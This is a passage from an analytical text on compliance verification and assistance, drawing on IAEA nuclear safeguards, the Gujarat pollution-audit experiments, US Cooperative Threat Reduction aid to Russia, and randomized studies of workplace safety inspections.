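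Two sets of numbers make it possible to check the treaty's promise not to divert material to weapons. The first are significant quantities, which are roughly the amounts that might be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA sets the significant quantity at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at the amount that contains 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The error in the example above is ten times the plutonium figure, so inspectors at such a plant can't rely on the annual accounts alone. The second are timeliness goals, which specify how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. These are normally one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state needs longer to make a weapon from the less refined materials.

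*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) models agreements with a "critical time", the longest that a breach can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose. Under such an agreement, a successful inspection must detect any breach within that time.

Material accounting covers only what a state has declared, which is a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had inspected regularly. Even if inspectors were likely to detect a diversion of declared material, they were unlikely to detect a separate, undeclared programme.

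In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare more of its activities, including uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared nuclear material. But states can decline the protocol, and those hiding nuclear activities have the most reason to do so.

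Wider access also forces inspectors to choose where to look, because they can't visit every place they are allowed to. Canty and Avenhaus (1996), in *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities*, derive the probability of visiting each location from a subjective judgement of its importance. Dividing effort between countries is more delicate. Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty originally stressed objectivity, and they look for a formal rule. Governments have reason to want one, because an inspectorate that follows its suspicions may catch more violations, but the states it singles out will call it biased.

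Most treaties do not provide for outside inspection. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, notes that human rights bodies rarely do more than collect governments' reports on themselves, and that the world trade system acts only when a state complains. She attributes these differences to whether governments want to protect the victims of a breach and whether the victims can easily detect it themselves. An exporter notices an illegal tariff at once, but nobody would notice a few kilograms of plutonium leaving a store in another country, so someone has to inspect the store. By this reasoning, outside inspection is most useful where no victim would notice a breach in time.

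Inspection rights can also disappear. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. The treaty and its inspection rights expired in February 2026, when neither country had inspected the other's bases for almost six years. They can still count each other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries.

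### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike nuclear inspectors, who work for an international agency, most auditors work for the party they audit. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can distort their reports. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years.

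Under the old rules, which looked strict, auditors visited three times a year, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for filing false reports. But plants in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

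In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

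Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked readings in the comparison group, where auditors did not expect it. For particulates in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range that makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the comparison group's audit readings falsely showed compliance.

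The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, they had been reporting only about a third of violations, and reported more than four fifths in the treatment group. This large rise in d required no extra visits by auditors. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so better auditors don't explain the rise. Some false reporting continued in the treatment group, since auditors' readings still clustered just below the limit more than the rechecks did.

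Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and her co-authors argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

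The effect on compliance was much weaker. In the comparison group, 57 percent of readings were within the legal limit. The share in the treatment group was only 2.7 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made the reductions, and most of them probably remained above the limit. The regulator's penalties may explain this. Its records show that plants exceeding the limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their utilities in under 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit. In the compliance model, honest audits raised p for every plant, but the penalty L was large only for the worst ones.

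The researchers applied their changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses. Reported pollution in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so another change that year could have contributed. They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

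They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. The cost estimate is incomplete, however, and the experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors. The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether, as about three in ten did each year in both groups.

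### More inspections

Another option is to inspect more often. The same researchers tested this in Gujarat at the same time, using the regulator's own inspectors instead of private auditors. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for the treated plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that those plants increased their compliance only slightly.

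Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the random visits were badly targeted. When the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, they estimate that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also find that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

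The results of the two experiments are consistent. Raising q evenly across all plants sends many inspectors to plants with little to find, or where the regulator wouldn't punish what they found. Raising d makes existing visits more useful, including those to the worst offenders. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiments involved different kinds of inspector and neither directly compared spending the same money on better audits with spending it on more audits.

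These findings are compatible with inspection-game theory, in which inspectors should be unpredictable, because visits can be unpredictable without being equally likely everywhere. According to Avenhaus, inspectors should put more effort where a breach would be more profitable, even though breaches will still be concentrated there. A regulator can visit the likely worst offenders ten times as often as the others and still choose the dates at random. Letting officials choose their targets creates a risk that they will spare their friends.

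### Where audits fail

When the audited party chooses its auditor, an honest auditor may lose the next contract. This problem extends well beyond Gujarat. In every audit market Duflo and her co-authors knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They cite research that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Concern for reputation can help, particularly in a market with few audit firms, but they consider recent American financial history evidence that it isn't enough on its own. Random assignment also has a drawback, because an auditor may need months to understand a complicated organisation. Assignments of several years may work better there than a new draw every year.

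A party can pass an honest audit while the harm continues if the standard is too narrow or the party knows when auditors will visit. Inspectors could find Iraq's declared nuclear material in order while scientists worked on a bomb in another building. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution filters or turn down its boiler that day, and the auditor would truthfully record clean air.

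Even a correct audit finding can have no effect if the regulator doesn't act on it. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator thought the audit reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, and industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up. The unreliable reports and the lack of follow-up probably sustained each other, since the regulator had no reason to act on reports it didn't trust and auditors had little reason to improve reports that nobody used.

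Dai points out that the body that can collect information about a breach may not be able to act on it. The IAEA can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but it can't impose sanctions itself, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration, and the agency reported the country to the Council the following year. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

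Finally, a party may be unable to fix what an auditor finds. Company C in the compliance model couldn't pay for the missing controls even if an audit listed them, and a published report might show thieves the company's weaknesses. The same report could help someone with money to give or engineers to lend by showing what the company lacks. Dai similarly argues that treaties depend on information about who is complying even when they treat breaches as problems to manage.

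## How assistance works and where it fails

Assistance makes compliance more likely by lowering the part of the implementation cost, k, that a party has to bear itself. For this to work, someone must identify what the party lacks and offer suitable help, and the party must accept it. The help must then arrive, the party must use it as intended, and someone must keep it working after the donor leaves. If each of these six steps independently had a 90 percent chance of success, all six would succeed only about 53 percent of the time.

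Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US programme that helped former Soviet states secure and destroy weapons, went through all six steps over more than twenty years. Government auditors followed it closely, so its failures are unusually well documented.

### Dismantling Soviet weapons

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the US Congress feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. That November, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed what became the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act. It allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million to help destroy, transport and safeguard the weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed, it had more than 11,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat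 Reduction*.

In June 1992 the United States and Russia signed an "umbrella agreement" that provided the legal framework for the aid. It exempted the aid from Russian taxes, protected the donor and its staff from liability, and gave the United States the right to examine how Russia used the aid. The Defense Department then signed narrower agreements with Russian agencies, setting out the help and the budget for each kind of project.

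Most of the help came as equipment, training and contracted work instead of cash. The programme's rules favoured American suppliers, which probably made the programme easier to defend in Congress. The Defense Department's contracting rules also required access to confirm that recipients were using equipment properly, and equipment with serial numbers is easier to trace than money.

The aid was also one reason Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up all the nuclear weapons on their territory, since the United States promised them money as well as technical help. Money can make up for some of the forgone advantage, g, which technical help alone can't do.

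By 31 January 2014, the programme had helped to deactivate 7,616 warheads, 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers and silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines, according to official figures reproduced by the Congressional Research Service. The Energy Department ran a parallel effort to protect nuclear material with fences, cameras, access controls and equipment for measuring stocks. By March 2003, the United States had provided $6.4 billion for all such programmes, and these systems were helping to protect 32 percent of Russia's weapons-usable material, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, testimony by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

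Secured buildings are harder to count than destroyed missiles because "secure" is harder to define. In 2007 GAO found that the Energy Department was counting buildings as "secured" after only limited upgrades, even where it planned further work. These totals also don't show what Russia would have done without help.

### Getting permission to help

Russia needed the money but didn't always accept the help. GAO reported in 2003 that work to protect weapons sites was going slowly because Russia was withholding access to many of them. For several years Russia wouldn't tell the United States exactly how many warhead storage sites needed better security. An agreement in February 2003 allowed some access. The American and Russian presidents promised in 2005 to speed up the work, and American agencies finished upgrades at the agreed sites by the end of 2008.

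The joint plan that GAO examined in 2007 left out two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material because Russia had refused access to them. Donors learn about a site when they install equipment such as cameras there, so a party may refuse help at exactly the sites where weak security would be most dangerous. The refusal wasn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, since Russia had kept these sites secret for decades and the United States, which was offering the help, had been its main adversary.

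### The rocket-fuel plant

Russia couldn't dismantle its liquid-fuelled missiles without somewhere to put the fuel. It asked the United States to help dispose of 30,000 metric tons of heptyl, a rocket fuel, and 123,000 tons of oxidiser, which makes the fuel burn. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002), the department first agreed to supply incinerators, then decided in 1994 to seek bids for another method of disposal. In April 1995 it hired a contractor to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that would turn the heptyl into commercial products.

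The diagnosis was reasonable at first. Russia's launches of heptyl-fuelled space rockets had fallen from 34 in 1990 to 20 in 1992, and by the mid-1990s the military's storage tanks were full. In December 1992, Russian officials said they would use some of the missile fuel for space launches, but they expected to need only 3,000 tons.

In September 1993, however, the United States signed an agreement that allowed Russia to sell space launches to foreign customers. Russia stopped making new heptyl, and in 1996 it decided to reprocess missile fuel for its Proton rockets, each of which burns more than 170 tons. Its launches used about 12,500 tons between 1995 and June 2002. The total could be over 25,000 tons with engine tests included, assuming Russia tested every rocket with a full load.

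The Defense Department learned of this in early 2002, when the plant was almost finished and the storage tanks almost empty. By July it had spent $95.5 million on the plant and on a companion project for the oxidiser, which it cancelled at the design stage. Guarding and maintaining the idle plant cost more than $197,000 a month. Officials estimated that its most valuable parts would sell for about $3 million.

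Russia's space agency, which represented the country in the project, gave several explanations. A senior official wrote that the plant should have opened by the end of 1997 and that Russia's situation kept changing, but he later said the delay had little to do with the decision to use the fuel. The agency's project manager said he had learned of the launches only in December 2001. The Defence Ministry was selling the fuel to a rocket manufacturer, while its fuels directorate, which owned and controlled the fuel, kept asking him when the plant would be ready. He put 75 percent of the blame for the silence on the ministry and 25 percent on his own agency. The inspector general's staff didn't ask the ministry for its side.

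The agreements made this easy. They didn't require Russia to deliver any fuel to the plant and provided no remedy if it didn't. The agency that signed for Russia had no control over the fuel. American project managers began listing risks in their plans in 2000, but never included the possibility that Russia would find another use for the fuel.

The donor's right to examine the aid was also too weak to help. The Defense Department had to give 30 days' notice and could inspect no more than three times a year. In 1996, 1998 and 1999, its inspectors checked the fuel containers it had supplied. A former member of the team said they compared serial numbers with a list and noted each container's location and condition. They lacked the equipment to look inside safely, so Russian escorts told them what the containers held. They had no right to see railway records or the storage tanks, and American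 officials had never asked for the right to measure the stock. Inspections then stopped for three years, because a 1999 revision of the umbrella agreement called for new procedures and the responsible Pentagon office didn't arrange to discuss them until July 2002. More such visits would probably not have helped, since inspectors couldn't tell from serial numbers that the fuel was gone.

After the failure, Russian agencies said they would accept twice-yearly reviews of every project and binding commitments on the use of aid. The Defense Department also obtained the right to audit income that Russia earned from the aid. In 2005 GAO put the combined cost of the fuel plant and another failed project in Russia at almost $200 million, but found that the department had managed the programme better since 2003.

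Russia hadn't broken its promise to dismantle missiles, and a shortage of fuel storage was no longer preventing it from doing so, so an audit of that promise might have found nothing wrong. To protect its money, the United States needed a separate check on whether Russia still needed the plant.

### Upkeep after the donor leaves

Security equipment lasts only as long as someone maintains it. Suppose Company C, which can raise 5 a year in the compliance model, receives the extra 2 it needs to buy a security system for 7. The company can run the system alone if that costs 4 a year, but if it costs 6, the company will need help every year afterwards. This dependence can develop even when both sides act in good faith.

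The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tried to prepare Russian sites to maintain their security without American help. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), it rated 25 sites on seven things they would need, including training, maintenance, performance tests and knowledge of the security system's running costs. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. But many sites still had low ratings, and some equipment from the early years was already out of date.

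US law originally set January 2013 as the deadline for Russia to take sole responsibility for these systems. In 2010 GAO judged that the NNSA was unlikely to meet that deadline, and Congress later moved it to January 2018. The extension could have been a sign of dependence or a sensible response to unfinished work. Russia ended most of the cooperation before the new deadline.

It did so in two stages. In October 2012 Russian officials said they were ready to let the umbrella agreement lapse, and it expired in June 2013. Russia could afford much of the work by then, and it objected to giving Americans access to its military sites without similar access to American ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that some US analysts thought Russia's wish for more balanced terms was reasonable. The two governments agreed to continue some work under a different arrangement, without Russia's Defence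 Ministry. In December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Russian actions in Ukraine, Russia stopped nearly all the remaining nuclear security cooperation.

This left some projects half done. At one site, several kilometres of modern fencing, guard towers and sensors were incomplete. At another, Russia pulled out before signing contracts for a $1 million guard building and $300,000 of software.

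The United States also lost most of its information about the sites' condition, which had come mainly from working there. Any donor that relies on its aid workers for information can lose it when the assistance ends. When GAO asked officials and outside experts about Russian sites several years later, they had little recent information. Some believed that Russia was spending enough to maintain security, while others doubted that it had replaced the American money. The outside experts worried most about theft by insiders, which Russian site managers tended to treat as less important than attack from outside. Russia refused GAO's request to interview its officials.

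### Helping states to be inspected

Assistance can also help a party meet the duties that make inspection possible. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must set up a national system to account for its nuclear material, and it bases its reports to the IAEA on this system. If the national accounts are poor, inspectors have trouble telling a diversion from a clerical mistake.

In September 2020 the agency launched COMPASS, a programme to strengthen these national systems and the authorities that run them. Each state first assesses its needs jointly with the agency, as *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)* describes. Help can then include training, measuring equipment, computers, software and legal advice. The agency and the state agree a work plan that includes a timetable and arrangements for monitoring progress. These procedures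 address some weaknesses of the rocket-fuel project, where nobody repeated the diagnosis as circumstances changed.

The pilot included Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan, and ended in March 2023. A Malaysian official told the IAEA that in two years the pilot had helped her department find gaps, review its regulations, write technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve training. The agency chose Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana for the next round.

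The Malaysian account is encouraging, but it comes from a recipient speaking to the donor. It also describes rules and training, which don't show that records of nuclear material became more accurate. A stronger test would compare errors in states' reports before and after they received help, preferably alongside reports from similar states that hadn't yet received it.

COMPASS is best suited to states that are willing but unable to report properly, as Bhutan was with its hazardous waste. Better records don't remove a government's reasons for running a secret weapons programme, but they can make one somewhat harder to hide, because inspectors who spend less time on muddled accounts have more time to look elsewhere. This kind of assistance therefore lowers k and may also raise p.

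### Matching requests with donors

Someone also has to match the states that need help with those that can provide it. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. States must pass and enforce laws against such groups acquiring these weapons, and control related materials, borders and exports. The Council recognised that some states would need help and invited others to provide it. A committee of the Council collects requests, circulates them to possible donors, and keeps a list of what donors offer.

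This is cheaper than running an aid programme, but the committee has no large budget of its own to meet requests. Many early requests were also too general for a donor to act on. A government that asked for "help with border control" might have needed a new law, forty radiation detectors or a training course, so the committee introduced a standard form for governments to give details.

Donors also have their own priorities. The Global Partnership, a group of governments that began paying for such work in 2002, made the resolution one of its aims in 2013. But each member decides where its money goes, and no central body sets priorities for the group, according to the Congressional Research Service. A well-written request can therefore go unanswered if no donor considers it urgent.

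Matching has had such modest results that the Council, in Resolution 2325 (2016), urged the committee to take a more active part in it, including by visiting states. A successful match means only that a state has been offered help and perhaps accepted it, so the number of matches is a poor measure of how many states ended up with working controls. A state with a poor administration may also have trouble even describing what it lacks.

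### Diversion

Diversion means using assistance for something other than the commitment it was meant to support. In the compliance model, Company A needs aid of 2 to make compliance worthwhile. If it diverts half of what it receives, it needs 4, because only half of the aid lowers its implementation cost. The other half doesn't affect its decision, since it keeps that money whether or not it complies.

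If half the aid is diverted, securing Company A's compliance through aid costs 4 instead of 2, so better audits are the cheaper option if they cost less than 4. The donor could also check how the company uses the aid. If a check costing 0.5 prevented all diversion, the total cost of aid and checking would be 2.5.

Giving equipment instead of cash makes diversion harder but not impossible. Inspectors found that Russia had used some of the containers meant for missile fuel to hold an oxidiser for shorter-range missiles that the United States had, at that stage, also agreed to help destroy. This misuse was minor, but it would have mattered more if the containers had been carrying fuel to launch sites. The inspectors couldn't establish whether they had.

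Donated equipment can free up a recipient's money for other uses even if it stays where the donor put it. If Company A had budgeted 2 for a security system and a donor then provides one, the company can spend the 2 on research. American opponents of Cooperative Threat Reduction made a similar complaint, that the aid was in effect paying for other Russian programmes. Inspecting the donated equipment cannot show whether they were right, because that depends on what Russia would have bought without the aid.

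### Paying for what would have happened anyway

A donor can waste money on an honest recipient by paying for something the recipient would have done anyway. Suppose ten companies each receive aid of 2, but five of them would have complied without it. The donor has spent 20 to secure five additional cases of compliance, or 4 each. This is as expensive as aid to Company A when half of that aid is diverted.

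The rocket-fuel plant came close to being a case of this, since Russia got rid of most of the fuel without it and made money by doing so. It is harder to tell for the rest of Cooperative Threat Reduction. Arms treaties already required Russia to destroy many of the missiles that the United States paid to dismantle, but the treaties didn't provide money for the work, and Russia's economy was extremely weak in the early 1990s. Without help, Russia might have dismantled the same missiles years later. Even a delay could have been dangerous if it left warheads in poorly guarded stores.

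Donors can limit this waste by paying only the extra cost of complying, as the fund for the ozone treaty aims to do. They still have to estimate that cost, and the recipient, who knows most about it, gains from a high estimate.

### Spending less to attract help

The prospect of aid can also lead a party to spend less of its own money, a problem economists call moral hazard. If donors help the companies with the worst security, a company that could pay for its own guards has a reason to wait for aid. If Company C's board responded to an offer of aid by cutting its security budget from 5 to 3, the donor would have to pay 4 instead of 2 for the same level of security.

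Something like this may have happened at Krasnoyarsk. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported that Russia had agreed to pay for some of the plant's equipment and infrastructure, but that the Defense Department later added them to its own contract. Russia may have held back because it expected the United States to pay, or it may have been short of money. Either would explain why the Defense Department took on the cost.

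A donor can require the recipient to maintain its own spending, or promise to match any increase. Both conditions reduce moral hazard, but they risk excluding the poorest parties, whose budgets may fall for reasons they can't control. A donor could instead base its aid on the recipient's situation before the programme was announced. A company then gains nothing by neglecting its security after the announcement, as long as it doesn't expect a second programme.

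### Help that makes the danger worse

Assistance can also make a party better able to do what it has promised not to do. In a 2009 article, *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued that civilian nuclear aid has helped to spread nuclear weapons, although governments had provided it partly as a reward for renouncing them. Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat.

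Fuhrmann argued that reactors and training lower the cost of a later weapons programme, so leaders who feel insecure are more tempted to start one. In one of his examples, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. He concluded that even apparently harmless aid, such as training scientists, carries some risk.

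In the compliance model, this kind of aid may lower k but raise g, because the party gives up more by keeping its promise once it can build a bomb. If the aid lowers k by 2 and raises g by 3, the party becomes less likely to comply.

However, a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements, both for the technology and as cover. The desire for weapons could therefore lead to the agreements, rather than result from them. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to test. Signed agreements are also a rough measure of aid, since some led to far larger transfers than others.

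Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, attributes the danger to a much narrower class of help. In his statistical analysis, countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive assistance", meaning weapon designs, bomb-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He didn't find the same effect for ordinary civilian aid. If he is right, donors can avoid most of the risk by withholding a few technologies.

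Nicholas Miller argued in a 2017 article that nuclear energy programmes also have political effects that discourage weapons. They attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to discover, and they make a country dependent on foreign suppliers, so sanctions would hurt it more. He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes hadn't been significantly more likely than other countries to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements, many of them with countries that never built a power station, so Miller's findings don't directly refute his. But they suggest that the same aid can increase both the temptation to break a commitment and the expected penalty for breaking it.

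Fuhrmann and Kroenig agree that help with enrichment or plutonium is dangerous, and disagree mostly about how much ordinary civilian aid matters. A donor can apply this distinction to other technologies by asking whether its help would be useful to a recipient that had decided to cheat. A lock on a plutonium store is of little use for building a bomb, while a course in plutonium chemistry could be very useful. Some aid is harder to classify. Devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a rival's nuclear weapons, for example, reduce the risk of an accident but might also make the rival more willing to deploy the weapons.

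## Studies that compare assistance with inspection

Nobody has assigned states at random to receive help or inspections, and there are too few treaties to make up for this with statistics. Firms offer better evidence, because regulators and large buyers visit thousands of them every year, some to advise and some to inspect, and researchers can count the injuries or violations that follow. The Gujarat experiments compared different kinds of audit, but several studies of other firms also cover assistance.

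An inspection in these studies usually involves more than an audit. Safety inspectors can order changes and start proceedings that can lead to a fine, and many also explain how to fix the problems they find. The measured effect of an inspection may therefore combine a higher chance of detection, a more credible penalty and the inspector's advice.

### Who asks for help

Firms mostly decide for themselves whether to ask for advice, while regulators pick most of the firms they inspect. In Washington State, an employer can request a consultation to identify hazards. It must correct any violations the adviser finds but receives no citation for them, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Injury Claims after Inspection* (2018). An employer that requests a consultation probably cares about safety already and might have improved without one. In the compliance model,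 consultations attract willing firms like Company C, while inspectors also visit unwilling ones like A and B. Even if injuries fell equally after both kinds of visit, sending advisers to the inspected firms instead might not have reduced injuries there at all.

The timing of a request can also mislead. A small firm that averages one injury claim a year may have three in a bad year and then ask for help. It will probably have fewer claims the following year even if nobody visits. This regression to the mean makes any visit that follows a bad year look effective, including an inspection prompted by an accident.

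Some firms ask for advice because they fear an inspection. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to write to workplaces with above-average injury rates to warn them of a possible inspection and suggest several sources of help, including its own consultation service. Abt Associates' *The Effect of High-Rate Letters on OSC Requests* (2024) describes these letters. If a firm requests a consultation after receiving one, researchers can't attribute what the firm then does to assistance alone.

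Researchers can adjust for a firm's size, industry and past injuries, but not easily for its managers' motives. Random assignment solves that problem. It still has limits, because a regulator can force an inspection on a firm but can't make its managers use advice.

### Inspection on its own

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The study found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. This is good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but it doesn't show whether advice would have worked as well,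 because no group received advice instead.

A federal programme gave a similar result. Under Site-Specific Targeting, OSHA inspected workplaces outside construction that had two to four times the average US injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. OSHA chose some of these workplaces at random, which made it possible to estimate the effect of inspections. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2023 article by the same three researchers, estimates that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9 percent. It also calculates that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces better.

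Less rigorous studies tend to find larger effects. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, pooled twelve studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 43 percent. Almost all the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular programme. The two newest studies, including the federal one, found a reduction of 11 percent. The review could pool only five studies on breaches of safety rules. The estimated reduction in breaches was 32 percent, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

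The prospect of a penalty seems to make inspections more effective. A review by Tompa and colleagues (2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries at the inspected workplace, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Effectiveness of Compliance Activities*. In the studies that Schubert and colleagues reviewed, high penalties made enforcement more effective, but low ones did not. They also cite research in which repeat violations became less common after inspections at companies with at least 250 employees but more common at companies with up to 20. The small companies may have lacked the staff or money to correct what inspectors had found.

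### Assistance from the US Environmental Protection Agency

Some firms break rules because they misunderstand them. When fewer than half of New Hampshire's hazardous waste producers met a training requirement, state officials blamed a common belief that the safety training required by OSHA also covered hazardous waste. A fact sheet might correct this belief more cheaply than a fine. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such help since the mid-1990s through guides, workshops and advisory visits.

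Stafford (2011), in *Do 'Carrots' Work*, avoided part of the selection problem by measuring how much help each EPA region gave instead of which facilities asked for it. In 2006, the number of advisory visits per 100,000 regulated facilities ranged from 6 in the Great Lakes region to 1,466 in the region that includes Colorado and Utah. Stafford then examined whether 348,838 hazardous waste producers had violations in 2007. Inspectors find violations only at the facilities they visit, and they visit facilities where they expect violations, so she estimated the chances of an inspection and of a violation together in one statistical model.

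Assistance was associated with fewer violations at facilities that produced 100 to 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month. A typical one had about a 19 percent chance of a violation, and two more advisory visits per 1,000 regulated facilities in its region lowered that by 1.7 percentage points. Facilities that produced more than 1,000 kilograms had about a 35 percent chance of a violation, but Stafford found no sign that assistance reduced it. They may not have needed help, or the EPA may not have offered the kind they needed.

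More inspections were also associated with fewer violations. Across all facilities, 18 more inspections per 1,000 hazardous waste facilities in a state lowered the chance of a violation by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for two more advisory visits per 1,000 regulated facilities in a region. These figures don't show that an advisory visit reduces violations more than an inspection does. A region covers several states, and its rate counts every facility the EPA regulates, so two more visits per 1,000 in a region could mean far more visits than 18 more inspections per 1,000 in one state.

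If assistance worked mainly because of the threat of penalties, it should have improved compliance more where penalties were higher. Stafford found this only among the smallest producers, and the opposite among the largest. Her evidence that assistance improves compliance is also fairly weak. It covers a single year, the main results are significant only at the 10 percent level, and it compares only ten regions, which may differ in other ways that affect compliance.

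### Inspectors and advisers in Washington State

Washington State has compared enforcement visits with consultations since 2002, using workers' compensation claims as a measure of safety. *Workplace health and safety regulations* (Baggs, Silverstein and Foley, 2003) was an early study in the series. A follow-up, *Impact of enforcement inspections and consultation visits on claims rates in Washington* (2007), covered single-location employers between 2002 and 2005. At fixed sites such as factories, claims rates fell by 15.9 percent after enforcement visits and rose by 0.4 percent at firms that received no visit. Claims rates showed no statistically significant change after consultations.

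Later studies were more favourable to consultations. *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims* (Foley, Fan and colleagues, 2012) pooled ten years of data. It found that claims fell 4 percent at inspected workplaces relative to uninspected ones, and it found weaker evidence of a similar fall after consultations. Where inspectors issued a citation, claims for injuries other than musculoskeletal ones fell 20 percent. *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025) gives the following average changes in claims rates over the five years to 2023, adjusted for firm size and past claims.

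| Type of visit | Fixed sites | Mobile sites, such as construction and transport |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2% | −3.1% |
| Inspection | −21.8% | −6.8% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% |

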